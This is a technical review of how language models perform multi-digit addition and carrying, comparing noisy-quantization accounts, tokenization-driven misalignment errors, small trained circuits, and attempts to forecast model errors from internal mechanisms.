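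The correction is also not strong evidence for the theory behind it, because a probe that predicts the correct digit and overwrites the model's output reached 89.13 per cent on the same task. With Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers, this simpler method did better than the correction, at 95.5 per cent compared with 94.6. Both results show that the final layer often contains enough information to determine the correct digit when the model outputs a wrong one.

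### Does the noise grow with size?

The first prediction, that noise grows in proportion to the quantity, could mean several things for carrying.

The noise could grow with the potential. Under Weber's law, it would be twice as large at a potential of 2 as at 1, so the walls of the bathtub would be less steep around 2. Wen and colleagues fitted one noise level to the whole range and did not report separate values. Their reasonable fit suggests that constant noise is roughly right, but it does not test whether the noise grows with the potential.

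The noise grows with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25 no potential is safe, because the formula gives an error rate of about 5 per cent even halfway between whole numbers. The noise also grows faster than Weber's law predicts. The average potential rises only from 1.5 to 2.5 between three numbers and five, so noise proportional to it would reach about 0.08. If each number added its own independent error, the noise would reach only about 0.065. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's attention is spread more thinly when it combines more digits, which would limit how well it gathers information rather than how well it represents quantity.

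A comparison between columns comes closer to the human pattern. A noise level of 0.05 corresponds to an error of 5 in the sum of the pieces to the right of the hundreds column, and an error of 50,000 for the millions column. If σ is the same in both, the error grows in proportion to the numbers involved, as Weber's law requires. However, this would be true of any system that treats each column in the same way, even one that only uses the next column or two. Wen and colleagues also found that the first and last digits of the answer did not follow the usual curve, and they pooled the columns in between for the main fit, so they have not shown that σ is constant across them. They say that longer numbers bring more noise, but Qwen3-8B had about the same noise level on twelve-digit numbers as Qwen3-4B on ten-digit ones. This comparison is inconclusive because the models differ.

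### Carrying in people

Psychologists have found that carrying has a continuous component in people too. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, had 17 men choose between two possible answers to additions such as 27 + 48 while in a brain scanner. Their response times rose by about 44 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in the sum of the unit digits. Once the researchers had accounted for this sum, knowing whether a problem required a carry did not significantly improve their prediction of response times.

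The brain data suggested two processes, though the statistical threshold was lenient. The need for a carry was associated with more activity in language areas of the left hemisphere and in the basal ganglia, while a larger units sum was associated with more activity in parietal regions linked to quantity. A larger study, *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (Artemenko and Avcil, 2026), analysed 166 children, younger adults and older adults. In all three groups, both the need for a carry and the size of the units sum affected response times in addition, but the brain measurements were inconclusive about whether different areas were responsible.

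Human difficulty follows a different pattern from the model's bathtub-shaped error curve. People find 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39 because its units add up to 11 rather than 16. For a model that rounds down a noisy potential, 24 + 37 is the riskier sum, because its potential of 1.1 is closer to a whole number than the 1.6 of 17 + 39. Anyone predicting the model's errors from human difficulty would therefore wrongly expect more errors on 17 + 39.

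### Exact digits from an approximate quantity

In short sums, approximate and exact computation are fairly separate, because the model only needs the estimate of size to choose among answers ten apart. In longer sums, every digit except the last depends on both kinds of computation. The model has to add the digits in the column exactly, estimate the potential, and round the estimate to a whole number, so the output digit doesn't show how uncertain the estimate was.

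In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 1,315,288,899,060 and Qwen3-4B wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The columns to the right of the millions add up to 899,060, a potential of 0.90, which the model seems to have rounded up to a full carry. The answer is off by less than one part in ten million, so a person checking it by estimate would not notice the error.

In a wrong carry, the exact part works and the estimate is only slightly off, but one digit is wrong by one, possibly in the millions column. This doesn't quite match either of the errors in the third prediction, a near miss or an answer of the wrong size. Knowing how close the potential is to a whole number is more useful for predicting such an error than knowing which of the two routes is weaker.

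### Other models and multiplication

The noisy quantization model has mainly been used to describe errors after they happened. Wen and colleagues fitted σ to the errors they observed and measured the fit on those same errors. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B had the same periodic pattern, with noise levels of 0.05 and 0.07 and an R² of at least 0.70.

Some networks carry in a more step-like way. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small two-layer networks only on three-digit addition until they made no errors. The first layer separated column sums of 10 or more from the rest and treated sums of 9 as a special case. An attention head in the second layer then helped determine where a carry was needed, and the last MLP added it. When Kruthoff switched off that MLP, the networks still added the digits in each column but nearly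 always left out the carry.

Training may turn a continuous carry into a discrete one. Wen and colleagues examined another network trained only on addition. Before training was complete, bridges connected its digit clusters and its errors followed the bathtub pattern. Once it was fully trained, the clusters were more isolated. If general-purpose models follow the same course, the bathtub pattern could be a sign of incomplete learning and might disappear with more training on arithmetic.

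Some evidence also comes from multiplication, where carries can be much larger. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The best network got 89 per cent of the products right with spaces between the digits, but only 1 per cent without them. The space before each digit gave the network a position where it could prepare that digit. The researchers found the carry values, from 0 to 30, arranged in order around a ring at these positions.

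Satariyan and colleagues could also change the carry, which Dalton could not do in Olmo. For one of the middle digits, they replaced the activity at the preceding space with activity from another product with a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. Making this swap after the fifth of six layers produced the digit implied by the new carry in 84 per cent of cases. The same swap worked much less often for some other columns. Because the column sums nearly always matched, the swapped activity might have contained the carry plus the column sum rather than the carry alone. The errors that remained after training were almost always off by one, which could result from either a slightly wrong carry or a small error in the digit's position on its circle.

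## Longer numbers and unfamiliar layouts

To add two 50-digit numbers, a model has to get about 50 carries right and keep the digits of both numbers in the correct columns. In a large test of commercial models on long sums, published in February 2026, Bie and colleagues found that most errors were mistakes in carrying or in lining up the digits.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They gave the 10,000 sums to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They marked leniently, counting the number closest to the right answer when a response contained several.

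Every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

A model makes a misalignment error when it adds two numbers with one of them shifted. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5555550 and 123456, which gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002 per cent of the time.

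An error counted as a close carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too low and the column to its right totalled 10, or if the digit was one too high and that column totalled 9. The total includes any carry into the column. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column totals 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so a model that starts its answer with 3 has missed the carry. In 147 + 252 = 399, the tens column totals 9, so a model that starts with 4 has added a carry that should not be there. If wrong digits were random, only about 2 per cent of them would fit this definition.

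| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | both directions | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. The other errors included runaway answers, which were at least 50 per cent too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

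### The three-digit rhythm

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer splits a 51-digit number into 17 three-digit tokens, while a 52-digit number has an extra token at the end with a single digit. Bie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more likely to make mistakes when numbers contain these short tokens.

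The short token at the end is a better explanation for the repeating pattern than the mismatch between the answer's digit groups and those of the two numbers. An extra digit in the answer causes that mismatch in roughly 60 per cent of random sums at every length, so the mismatch can't explain the pattern.

The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied in a cycle of three, unlike those of the models with single-digit tokens. The models typically shifted a number by the length of one full token, which is three places for Claude and GPT-4o and one place for Gemini and Gemma.

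The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so the difficulty may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than from longer tokens themselves. These models also differ in size and training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse avoided this problem by changing the grouping within a single model, and found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right.

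### Independent carry errors

With random digits, a carry enters a column about half the time. The column's total is 9 if its digits add up to 9 and no carry comes in, or if they add up to 8 and one does. Ten of the hundred digit pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 8, so the total is 9 in about 9.5 per cent of columns. By the same reasoning, it is 10 in another 9.5 per cent, so about 19 per cent of columns are close carries.

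Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in other columns. If a sum has n close carries and nothing else goes wrong, the probability of a correct answer is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

A 50-digit sum has about 9.5 close carries. If p is 2 per cent, the model gets about 93 per cent of 20-digit sums right, 83 per cent of 50-digit sums and 68 per cent of 100-digit sums. A small error rate in each column therefore produces a large decline over many columns.

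To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They set p for each model to match its error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly i successes before a mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry, perhaps because few digits remain to its right.

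If this account is right, a long chain of carries is not difficult in itself. In 777 + 555, every column produces a carry, but the column totals are 12, 13 and 13, so none is close to the threshold for a carry. Dalton's results for Olmo are compatible with this. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length it didn't fall steadily as the longest carry chain grew.

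### Comparison with a noisy carry signal

The noisy quantization model, in which a language model rounds an imprecise carry potential to a whole number, also implies that wrong carries in two-number sums should occur mostly when the potential is close to 1. The potential is between 0.9 and 1 when a column totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 when it totals 10. With the noise level of 0.05 that Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B, about 98 per cent of wrong carries in random two-number sums would occur in columns that total 9 or 10.

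This agreement between studies is not a forecast, because both teams fitted their formulas to errors they had already observed, in different models. The two accounts disagree about which close carries are likely to cause errors. If errors are independent with a fixed p, 150 + 240 and 147 + 252 are equally risky, because the tens column adds up to 9 in both. On the noisy account, the second sum is much riskier, because its potential is 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the first.

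The difference matters more for accurate models. A noise level of 0.05 implies an error in about 20 per cent of close carries. The 2 per cent in the example above would require noise of about 0.005. Nearly all the errors should then occur where the potential is within 0.01 of a whole number, as it is in only about one close carry in ten. Sorting the errors by the digits further to the right would be a better test than counting successes before the first mistake. The count can't settle the question because random digits scatter the risky columns through the number, so the pattern would look almost the same.

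The noisy account may also be limited to addition. *Close enough?* (2026) did not find the same pattern in the multiplication errors of two small Qwen3.5 models. Wrong digits in the tens column were 12.7 times more likely to differ from the correct digit by an even number than by an odd one. A slightly wrong carry would usually change the digit by one, so these errors must have another cause. The paper notes that carry potentials vary far more in multiplication, which might hide the pattern.

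### Why misalignment fits neither pathway

In the misaligned example, the answer is 5679006 instead of 679011. It is more than eight times too large, so even a very rough estimate would rule it out. It also ends in 6 instead of 1. Damage to a single pathway would have left either the approximate size or the last digit correct, so it doesn't explain this answer.

Yet the model correctly adds the digits it has paired in each column. It has paired the wrong digits, and this pairing comes before both pathways. Attention brings the digits together, so it is a natural place to look for the cause, though Bie and colleagues did not examine any model's internals.

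The human distinction between estimating and calculating doesn't predict this error either. The nearest human equivalent is writing two numbers out of line and then adding each column correctly. In the triple-code model, this kind of written calculation depends on the visual code.

In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tries to apply the human distinction more widely by dividing failures with numbers into two groups. Representational failures correspond to a faulty number sense and include those caused by tokenization. Procedural failures correspond to faulty exact calculation and include those on long numbers. The division is of little help in predicting misalignment, which belongs to both groups because it occurs in long numbers and depends on how the tokenizer splits them.

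Experiments with training also suggest that aligning digits is a separate skill. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that models trained on sums up to a certain length often failed sharply on numbers a few digits longer. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a label for each digit's column, the model could handle longer numbers, even though the labels contain no rule for carrying.

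### Tests of late-2026 models

The models in the test by Bie and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten newer language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216, and Gemini 4 Argon answered 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

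This is a large improvement on models that made errors at 20 digits. The 40 longest sums contain roughly 5,000 close carries, so even if all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were on close carries, it got only about 0.06 per cent of them wrong. If it got 2 per cent of them wrong, it would get only about 2 per cent of 1,000-digit sums right.

The two tests are not directly comparable, because Mohsenvand allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, enough for a model to write out a long calculation and handle a few digits at a time. These results are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model carries in one step. The sample is also small, at 20 problems per length, so a model that gets all 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14 per cent at that length.

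Smaller and cheaper models still do worse. Five open-weight models scored between 149 and 199, losing points mostly because they ran out of tokens on the longest problems, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 121. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors, by contrast, were complete answers, well within the token limit, and looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

An informal test of multiplication suggests similar progress. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) asked models to multiply pairs of numbers with up to nine digits, five times each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, whereas no model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the earlier test, which used a rounded number as the correct answer to the nine-digit problem.

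### A small model that fails in stages

A low score on long sums can reflect several different failures. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (March 2026), Seine Shintani separated them using a one-layer network small enough to control completely. The training data contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the network had seen every rule for adding one column that it would need for longer numbers.

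Five sets of test problems each added a new difficulty:

- the familiar layout, as in 49+07=056
- the same values in a longer layout, as in 049+007=0056
- three-digit numbers with no carry into the hundreds, as in 241+320=0561
- three-digit numbers with such a carry, as in 289+173=0462
- a carry into the thousands, as in 782+289=1071

The network got 92 per cent of the familiar problems right, but only 0.08 per cent when the layout changed. Giving it better information about each digit's position raised the share of correct characters but not of correct answers. Accuracy on the longer layout improved only when training included the same 10,000 sums in that layout. It then rose to 44 per cent, but accuracy on the familiar layout fell to 59 per cent.

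The network still failed completely on three-digit numbers without a carry into the hundreds. In its training data, the hundreds digit of the answer was always 1 if the tens produced a carry and 0 if they didn't. The network had learned to use this position as a carry flag. For 241 + 320, it therefore favoured a 0 in the hundreds place instead of the correct 5.

Shintani fixed this by adding training examples aimed at the carry. On three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, the network then got the top two digits right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent after the same amount of extra training on familiar examples. The difference shows that the content of the extra examples mattered, not just their number.

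The next problem was recomposition, or attaching the right lower digits to the right upper ones. Even when the top two digits were correct, both lower digits were correct only 5 per cent of the time. Training on the lower digits alone helped somewhat, but training on them together with the correct upper digits worked better. In a one-layer network whose carry problem had already been repaired, this joint training raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 39 to 59 per cent.

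After this repair, when a larger two-layer network got the top two digits right, its remaining errors were almost all in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too small if there was no carry into the hundreds and too large if there was. Examples designed to correct this raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 66 to 82 per cent.

These networks are tiny, and Shintani did not trace their circuits, so commercial models may fail in a different order. The layout result still shows that a random test set can suggest a network will generalise when it won't. If a developer trains on a random 80 per cent of the two-digit sums and tests on the rest, a program that applies only the single-column rules in its training data gets every test problem right. It gets none right when the test contains long carry chains that were absent from training.

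It shows another limit of the human distinction between estimating and calculating. Writing 49 + 07 as 049 + 007 changes neither the size of the numbers nor their last digits, so the distinction gives no reason to expect an error.

### Symbols, words and code

Changing the notation is another kind of unfamiliar layout. The fourth prediction from human research was that such a change should disrupt estimates less than exact digits. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Every answer was a single token.

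The researchers ranked neurons by how much each affected the correct answer in each of the three formats, then looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, between 100 and 500 shared neurons in each of the later layers supported the correct answer almost as well as all the neurons in that layer. Switching off the shared neurons quickly weakened that support, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

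The format still made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B got 21 per cent of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 48 per cent as word problems and 73 per cent as code. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model had solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication.

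They conclude that the model uses the same neurons in every format but sometimes fails to activate them properly. That is plausible, but neurons in the later layers may simply have carried over the right answer from the successful run. The experiment also doesn't show why the neurons were less active. The model may have misread the problem before it started calculating.

Neuron types offer a rough test of the prediction. Nikankin and colleagues sorted heuristic neurons by whether they respond to ranges of numbers, which reflect size, or to digit patterns and remainders. The totals below count the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the shared neurons of one Llama model.

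| Type of pattern | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns and remainders | 1,665 | 1,677 | 1,667 |
| Ranges | 617 | 546 | 647 |

If a change of format affected digits more, the first row should fall more than the second. The first row hardly changes, while the number of range labels falls by 12 per cent from symbols to code, so these figures don't support the prediction. They are not a strong test, however, because they cover only neurons that matter in all three formats, which favours similarity. Individual neurons also changed their labels often. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same labels in every format, and for the other operations it was 20 to 25 per cent.

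The study also changed the text around the numbers more than the numbers themselves, so sums written in words, such as "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", would be a more direct test.

### Exact substitutes

Running code makes the calculation itself exact. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and it stayed far more accurate than the other models. Bie and colleagues found that its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

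The model also has to write the correct calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) had three Qwen3 models express arithmetic problems in Lean, a language that a computer can execute. Average accuracy was higher than with written reasoning, and it fell less as the numbers got longer. As the problems required more operations, accuracy fell less than with written reasoning in only two of the three models, because the models still had to identify the operations and combine them correctly.

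Another approach is to build an exact circuit into the model's weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent add new attention heads and neurons to two small Qwen2.5 models. The agent calculated the new weights directly instead of training them on examples. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. In each of ten attempts, the resulting model answered all 3,000 test sums correctly, at lengths of up to 30 digits. After ordinary fine-tuning on 25,600 examples, the larger model got 91.5 per cent of sums right up to 12 digits, 13 per cent from 13 to 20 digits, and none beyond that.

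These circuits are not exact for every input. According to the agent's reports, they can fail when five to eight columns in a row have digits that add up to 9, with the number of columns varying between attempts. In 444447 + 555555, for example, the carry from the units has to pass through five such columns. A test of 3,000 random sums would contain a run this long less than a third of the time. Here, a description of the circuit identifies risky inputs that a large random test would probably miss.

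*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes a program that compiles circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into the weights of existing models. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits produced the right digits 99.2 per cent of the time in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and every time in Qwen 3.5 4B. Granite's errors came from rounding in a 16-bit number format. The circuits carry when a total passes a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, and rounding can move a total across it. Running the circuits with 32-bit numbers removed these errors.

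Other errors came from how the circuit and the rest of the model interact. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after a correct answer, and only 87 per cent of its complete answers to bare calculations were right. An early version of the circuit wrote its results in single-digit tokens, although Granite normally groups up to three digits in a token. With that version, Granite's score on 60 school word problems fell from 68 to 37 per cent. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens or continued badly from them. The circuit also does nothing when a number has more than six digits or contains a comma, so Granite answers those problems without it and makes its usual errors.

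Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, avoids both carry chains and misalignment by giving the network one small step at a time. Conventional software lays out the problem in columns and shows three cells to a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The model has only 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand proved that if the model handles all of them correctly and the software works as intended, the system is correct for numbers of any length. The model passed all 2,446 checks and solved all 220 comparison problems.

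The guarantee holds only if the model cannot see its earlier steps. Mohsenvand also proved that if it can see them, as when a language model writes out its working, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem. The guarantee also does not cover translating a question into a calculation. A version of Sketchpad trained for conversation wrote the wrong calculation for about 7 per cent of new word problems.

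## Using a mechanism to forecast errors before release

Mohsenvand could check every input that the network in Sketchpad might receive. A developer of an ordinary language model can test only a tiny fraction of the sums users might type, so it would help to know from the model's mechanism which to test.

### What counts as a forecast

A useful forecast has to predict which inputs the model will get wrong and remain accurate on new data. It should also find errors that ordinary testing would miss, or find the same errors as testing with much less effort.

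A developer can test a model on all 10,000 two-digit sums, so there is no need to forecast its errors on them. Testing every sum becomes impractical for longer numbers, because there are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers and ten billion times as many pairs of ten-digit numbers.

Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of long sums wrong. A tester who runs 1,000 random sums will see about ten errors. Suppose a forecaster then picks out 2 per cent of all long sums, and that group contains half of the errors. The error rate in the group is 25 per cent, so 1,000 random sums from it would produce about 250 errors.

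Random testing is a weak baseline for judging forecasts based on the mechanism. Those forecasts also have to improve on the guesses of a tester who understands addition but has never looked inside the model. Such a tester might guess that columns adding up to 9 are difficult, and test those.

Most of what researchers have learned about addition in language models does not meet this standard. Wen and colleagues fitted their bathtub curve to the errors it describes. The accuracies implied by the lookahead rule were not fitted, so they are closer to a forecast, but the rule points to the same columns as the informed tester's guess. Even detailed knowledge of a mechanism may not help, since a tester who counted matching heuristic neurons would have rated the problems Llama got wrong as safer than the ones it got right.

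A better approach is to derive a weakness from the circuit, construct inputs that should expose it, and run the complete model on them.

### Long carries in a one-layer network

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head reads the two digits in that column, another reads those one column to the right, and the third reads those two columns to the right. The MLP combines the results.

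As before, rᵢ is the raw sum of column i and cᵢ is the carry that enters it. The network's rule for the carry is

cᵢ = 1 if rᵢ₋₁ ≥ 10, or if rᵢ₋₁ = 9 and rᵢ₋₂ ≥ 10; otherwise cᵢ = 0.

For 45 + 55, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 10, so the rule correctly puts a 1 in the hundreds place. For 445 + 555, the carry starts in the units and must pass through both the tens and the hundreds to reach the thousands. The rule uses only the hundreds and tens, which both add up to 9, so it implies no carry and an answer of 0000 instead of 1000. If 555 becomes 565, the tens produce a carry, and the rule gives the correct answer, 1010.

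The rule thus predicts which of two equally long sums the model will get wrong, unlike the human distinction between estimating and calculating. Even a very rough estimate would rule out 0 as the answer to 445 + 555.

Quirke and Barez found that the network had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 but a high loss on sums like 445 + 555, meaning that it gave the right digits a low probability. They report losses rather than accuracies for these groups, but the rule implies an error rate. It fails when a column that adds up to 10 or more has at least two columns adding up to 9 directly to its left. With random digits, the probability is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 for each of the three columns where this can start, or 1.35 per cent in total. A program that followed the rule exactly would therefore get 98.65 per cent of five-digit sums right.

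A later paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the network's accuracy as about 99 per cent. This fits the rule well, but such a round figure can't confirm it in detail. Quirke and Barez also suspect that the network uses a better method for the first two digits of the answer.

It is less clear that the researchers forecast the failure. Their introduction presents it as a prediction that experiments confirmed, but their account of the training shows that they sorted the training sums into categories and found the problem in graphs of the loss. They derived the categories from an analysis of what any method of addition must do, not from the trained network. They had also added more sums with long carries to the training data because they knew that these were rare. The circuit explains why the network can't pass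 a carry through more than one column of 9, but someone could suspect that long carries are difficult without knowing the circuit.

Ordinary testing would also have revealed the problem. By the calculation above, the rule would get about 14 of 1,000 random five-digit sums wrong.

### Verifying a better circuit

Quirke and colleagues fixed the weakness by adding a second layer. Giving the one-layer network more examples with long carries had sped up training but had not reduced the loss, and adding attention heads had not reduced it either. This suggests that the limit came from the network's design rather than a lack of examples.

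The two-layer network sorts each column into one of three states: a definite carry, a possible carry (when the digits add up to 9) or no carry. It then combines the states:

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if rᵢ ≥ 10, or if rᵢ = 9 and cᵢ = 1; otherwise cᵢ₊₁ = 0.

In 445 + 555, the units produce a definite carry. This makes the possible carry in the tens definite, which in turn makes the one in the hundreds definite, so the thousands digit is 1. The network must determine the carry for every column before it writes the first digit. It uses 36 components for the whole calculation, compared with 21 in the one-layer network, counting each head or MLP separately at each position.

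Quirke and colleagues call a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested every kind of edge case, and have measured an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent. They trained several two-layer models for numbers of 5, 6 and 10 digits and concluded that all met this standard.

The edge cases matter because random tests rarely include them. A carry that starts in the units and passes through every other column occurs in about one of every 22,000 five-digit sums, though Quirke and colleagues give a frequency about half as high. In ten-digit sums, it occurs about once in two billion. A test of a million random ten-digit sums would almost certainly not include one, so a model could score 99.9999 per cent and still fail on every such sum. A tester who knows that the circuit must pass carries along can construct these sums directly.

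The researchers rejected two earlier hypotheses about the algorithm before settling on this one, which shows that their tests could expose a wrong explanation. The step in which the MLPs combine the three states is less certain, because the researchers only posit it.

The researchers also copied a verified addition network into a larger one and trained the result on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition. These mixed models were 99.999 or 99.9999 per cent accurate. In one of them, 42 of the 48 inserted components still helped with addition and 40 helped with subtractions that had a positive answer, so many were used for both tasks. Accuracy fell when the researchers repeatedly restored the original addition weights during training.

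A verified circuit gives researchers a good starting point for understanding a larger model, but further training can change the circuit. Quirke and colleagues do not call the mixed models known-good, because they don't fully understand the new algorithm.

### Inputs designed to fool a circuit

Research on tasks other than arithmetic provides clearer examples of using a circuit to predict which inputs will make it fail. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left few enough connections for the researchers to follow individual ones by hand.

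One task was to close a Python list, which ends with one closing bracket if it is flat but can end with two if it is inside another list. In the circuit for this task, a detector responds to every opening bracket. An attention head then averages the detector's activity, weighting the preceding text almost evenly. Another head checks whether this average is above a threshold. If it is, the model writes two closing brackets.

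Averaging over tokens is an unreliable way to count brackets, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in ten tokens, an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two, an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to write one closing bracket too few. If a comment before the flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the average can rise to 0.2, and we would expect the model to write one too many.

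Gao and colleagues predicted both weaknesses from the circuit, and the model made both mistakes. They tested the long lists on the complete model as well as the isolated circuit, and the failures varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a circuit in an easily traced model can reveal a weakness in another model that nobody has traced.

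In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used knowledge of a circuit to distort a different count. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has written since the last line break, although its tokens vary in length. Several attention heads compute this count together. Each multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

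The researchers looked at other kinds of text and found that some of these heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it separates sections and can be a sensible place to start counting. This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break.

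*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* then inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. The line break had a probability of 0.79 before the insertions, and it remained the most likely continuation with most strings. A few strings, mostly related to code or separators, severely disrupted this prediction. The disruption correlated with how much a string diverted the counting heads' attention.

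The prediction about "@@" was a real forecast, since it came from the heads' behaviour in other text and could easily have been wrong. But a tester who ran all 180 strings would have found the harmful ones without knowing anything about attention heads. The mechanism provided a reason to insert strings at all and to suspect those from code. The bracket circuit is similar. An experienced programmer might think to test brackets in comments, but would be less likely to suspect that a list's length alone could cause an error.

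These examples are also favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviour that a model performs consistently well. The failures that worry developers may have messier causes.

### Checking whether a mechanism still operates

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs still operates on each new input. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The answer depends on two variables: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers use sums of money the model handles well to find the part of the residual stream that carries such a variable.

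When a new input arrives, they copy this part of its activity into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. They know what each run should output if the copied part contains a properly computed variable. The score for the new input is

score = (runs with the expected output) / (all runs)

and a low score suggests that the model's answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, with two unfamiliar versions of each. For the prices, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

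The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise wrong answers. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for one unfamiliar version of each task, using the better variant of counterfactual simulation and the best of several confidence scores.

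| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence, different language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, different language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

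Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods' average. Its advantage was largest where researchers understood the mechanism well. On familiar exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little except their format, the model's confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.79.

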